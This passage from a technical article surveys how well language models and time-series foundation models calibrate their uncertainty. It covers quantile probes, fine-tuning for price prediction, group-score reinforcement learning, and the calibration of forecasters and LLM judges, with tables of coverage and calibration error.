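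Coverage of the stated intervals hardly changes with the nominal level. Epstein and colleagues propose that the model acts on only a random slice of its distribution, containing a share β of the probability. A stated interval with nominal level c then covers c × β of the full distribution. With β = 0.65, this gives 59% at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level, close to the measured figures. The theory is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, one can recover the full 90% interval by asking the model many times and taking the 0.05 quantile of the lower ends and the 0.95 quantile of the upper ends.

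Time-series foundation models, trained on large collections of series instead of text, come closer to nominal coverage. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of them in *Beyond Accuracy* and found that they were consistently better calibrated than two competitive baselines, with no systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. For a model introduced in *t₀* (2026), the band between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles contained 78.4% of outcomes against a nominal 80%, and the band between the quartiles contained 47.8% against 50%. The share of outcomes below each of eleven quantiles was within 1.4 percentage points of that quantile's level, so the bands' coverage does not come from errors that cancel at the two ends.

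These averages may hide differences. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that conclusions can depend on how far ahead the forecast extends and on how researchers combine results across series. Even so, someone who only needs intervals for a plain series of numbers has good reason to use a forecasting model. A language model is more attractive when a written description of the series adds useful information.

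### Training on the outcomes

Researchers can also use a language model's internal representations to predict real outcomes directly. The pinball loss is the same, but the target is the one value that occurred instead of 100 samples. Training then pushes average coverage of real outcomes towards the nominal level, for the same reason as with samples.

Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, used this approach to predict prices from descriptions of goods. They replaced the part of Mistral-7B that produces token probabilities with a layer that outputs 200 quantiles from the last token's final activation, then trained this layer and the language model together on the logarithms of real prices. For comparison, they trained a separate quantile network on fixed embeddings (vectors that another language model computed from the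 same text). They also built distributions from the prices of items with similar embeddings.

The table gives each method's calibration error and relative width. Calibration error is the gap between a quantile's level and the share of true prices below the predicted quantile, averaged over all levels and expressed in percentage points. Relative width is the average width of the 95% interval divided by the item's price.

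| Method | Measure | Amazon products | Used cars | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Calibration error | 4.2 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| | Relative width | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Quantile network on fixed embeddings | Calibration error | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| | Relative width | 16.8 | 13.4 | 33.4 |
| Prices of similar items | Calibration error | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| | Relative width | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 |

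The fine-tuned model has the narrowest intervals by far, but the worst calibration on cars and boats. The network on fixed embeddings is better calibrated on those two datasets, but an interval more than 13 times as wide as the price is useless to a buyer. This network is the closest of the three to a quantile probe trained on outcomes, so its result suggests that such a probe could achieve good average coverage while learning little about individual items.

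The fault may lie in the readout rather than the frozen representations. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) trains a small network that reads the activations of all the input tokens several times before giving a number. Across six datasets and four language models, its predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, including some that sample or score many candidate answers. The network has about 3.4 to 3.7 million trained weights, a tenth of what a quantile probe uses for one quantile. But it gives only point estimates, so the results do not show how well the same design would predict intervals.

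Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, changed the input as well. They append 99 special tokens to the text, one for each quantile. Each token gathers information from the description through attention, and a shared linear layer turns its final activation into a quantile. The input also lists eight similar items with nine quantiles of each item's prices. With a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter model on Airbnb listings, the average width of the 90% intervals was 5.1% of a listing's actual median price. The average was 11.8% for ordinary quantile outputs with the same eight similar items in the input.

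Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the outcomes, and Zhu and colleagues do not report coverage. It may be low, because the predicted quantiles miss the true ones by 27% on average, while the 90% interval extends only about 2.6% of the true median either side of its centre. For example, if a listing always costs $100, a predicted interval of $124 to $129 contains none of its prices. Coverage could still be reasonable if a few listings cause most of the error.

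The choice of loss seems to explain the narrow intervals. Each listing has several recorded prices, and Zhu and colleagues train mainly on the absolute difference between predicted quantiles and the quantiles of those prices. The model therefore learns how much one listing's price varies over time, but not how uncertain it is about the listing's general price level. When they applied the pinball loss to the same targets, the 95% intervals widened from 3.6% of the median to 151%, and a score for the whole distribution improved from 0.47 to 0.53. A buyer who has only the description needs an interval that allows for both kinds of uncertainty, though Zhu and colleagues reject the wide intervals as impractical.

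### Rewarding a set of samples

Another option is to train the language model so that its own samples match reality. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, have the model give 12 answers to each training question and score them as a group:

score = −(average distance from the answers to the true value) + ½ · (average distance between answers)

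The average distance between answers covers all ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself. The expected score is highest when the distribution of answers matches the distribution of outcomes. Each answer's reward is the group's score minus the score the group would have without that answer.

In their example, the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. The table compares the rewards under their method with those from scoring each answer by its squared error.

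| Answer | Squared-error reward | Contribution to the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 |

8 is the worst answer by squared error, so a model trained on that score would learn to avoid it. The group score gives 8 as much credit as 4, because without 8 all the answers would lie below the true value.

Park and colleagues tested the method on five datasets about the performance of computer code and the properties of molecules. Coverage of the 90% intervals was off by 3 points on average, compared with 15 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 42 points after training with squared-error rewards. An average error of 42 points means that many intervals were far too narrow. Park and colleagues applied the same correction to the variance of every model's samples before measuring coverage, so coverage without the correction may be further from 90%.

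A faithful quantile probe has the same calibration as its model. If the model was trained with the group score, the probe's intervals could come close to nominal coverage of real outcomes after a similar correction. An equally faithful probe's intervals would miss about half of the outcomes if the model was trained with squared-error rewards.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

For answers that are not numbers, researchers usually compare confidence with whether the answer was correct. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to forecast events. The probe predicted whether each forecast would prove correct, and they compared its predictions with the confidence stated in the model's answers. They used expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by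 confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

The probe had an error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts that the model stated with 93% confidence were correct only 70% of the time. The probe's error grew on questions from two news sources outside the training data but stayed below that of stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera, the probe's error was 0.140, about three times as large as on familiar questions, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. On questions from Sky Sports, it was 0.064, compared with 0.089.

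On the familiar questions, the probe was no better than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a wrong one 75.6% of the time with the probe and 75.8% with stated confidence. The probe's advantage therefore came from the scale of its probabilities, and rescaling the stated confidence might have given much the same improvement. In a separate test on competition mathematics, with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, rescaled stated confidence had an error of 0.125 and the probe 0.143. For GLM-4.5-Air, a general model without forecasting training, the probe did better than stated confidence on both ranking (78.3% against 69.1%) and calibration error (0.102 against 0.255).

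Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much of a forecast exists before the model starts to reason. They gave a 32-billion-parameter version an empty reasoning section, which forces it to answer at once. A single pass through the model recovered the distribution of the sampled forced answers with a correlation of 0.982. This method has a similar aim to the quantile probe, but it uses the model's output probabilities instead of a probe. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on only 67% of the test questions. The answers are mostly not numbers (typical questions ask for the name of a court or a stadium), so the result does not show that one pass can recover the quantiles of a numerical forecast.

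The experiment shows that the spread of a model's answers can be informative even when the model is overconfident. Sarfati and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by the entropy of the forced answers. Without reasoning, the model was right 54% of the time in the third with the least spread and 9% of the time in the third with the most. Spread therefore separated easy questions from hard ones, but when nearly all the probability was on one answer, that answer was wrong almost half the time. A probe that matched the spread perfectly would report almost no uncertainty for those questions.

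Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, directly compared sampling with training on outcomes in models that judge other models' answers. They trained linear probes to predict whether a judge had picked the better of two responses, according to human preferences or known correct answers. They compared the probes with the judge's stated confidence and with the agreement among ten sampled verdicts. The table gives the expected calibration error for Llama 70B.

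| Test data | Probe | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out correctness questions | 0.025 | 0.131 | 0.208 |
| JudgeBench, new and difficult | 0.077 | 0.145 | 0.243 |
| RewardBench, new and easier | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.052 |

Agreement among samples was the worst guide to correctness on the first two datasets, and a probe trained to reproduce that agreement would have learned its errors too. The outcome-trained probe did much better and needed about a tenth of the computation. But on RewardBench it was the least accurate. Judges are right more often on these questions, and the probe's confidence was too low. Its calibration depends on how difficult the new questions are compared with those in its training data.

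### Samples or outcomes as the training target

Which kind of label is easier to get depends on the task. Running the model produces samples for any series, and 100 samples describe the model's distribution for that series fairly well. Real outcomes require no computation for historical series, because the next value is already in the archive, but for a new product or a future event, the forecaster has to wait. Each series also has only one true next value, so learning the spread of outcomes requires many similar series. Vedula and colleagues used 500,000 Amazon products, and their fine-tuned model's typical price error fell from 40% with 1,000 training examples to 24% with 100,000.

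Training a probe on old outcomes is also risky because the language model may have memorised some of the series. Its activations may then contain the true next value, and the probe would predict intervals that are too narrow for new series. Memorisation is not a problem when the probe is trained on the model's samples to predict the model's behaviour, since a narrow distribution is then correct. However, the correct quantiles for a probe trained on samples depend on sampling settings such as temperature, while those for a probe trained on outcomes do not.

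A probe that predicts the model's samples on new series shows that the activations carry information about what the model will write, while one that predicts real outcomes shows that they carry information about the world, which the model may or may not use in its answers. For example, an outcome probe could correctly predict a wide interval for a series on which the model gives the same number every time. That would be evidence that the activations carry information the samples don't express, although the probe might have computed it from the input values.

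Replacing repeated sampling, or finding inputs on which a model gives erratic answers, requires a probe trained on samples. A shop deciding how much stock to order needs coverage of actual sales. It can train the probe on actual sales, or keep the probe trained on samples and apply a conformal correction, with actual sales instead of samples as the calibration values. In the opening example, this correction would nearly double the width of the intervals. The calibration series should be recent enough that the language model cannot have memorised them, or the correction will be too small.
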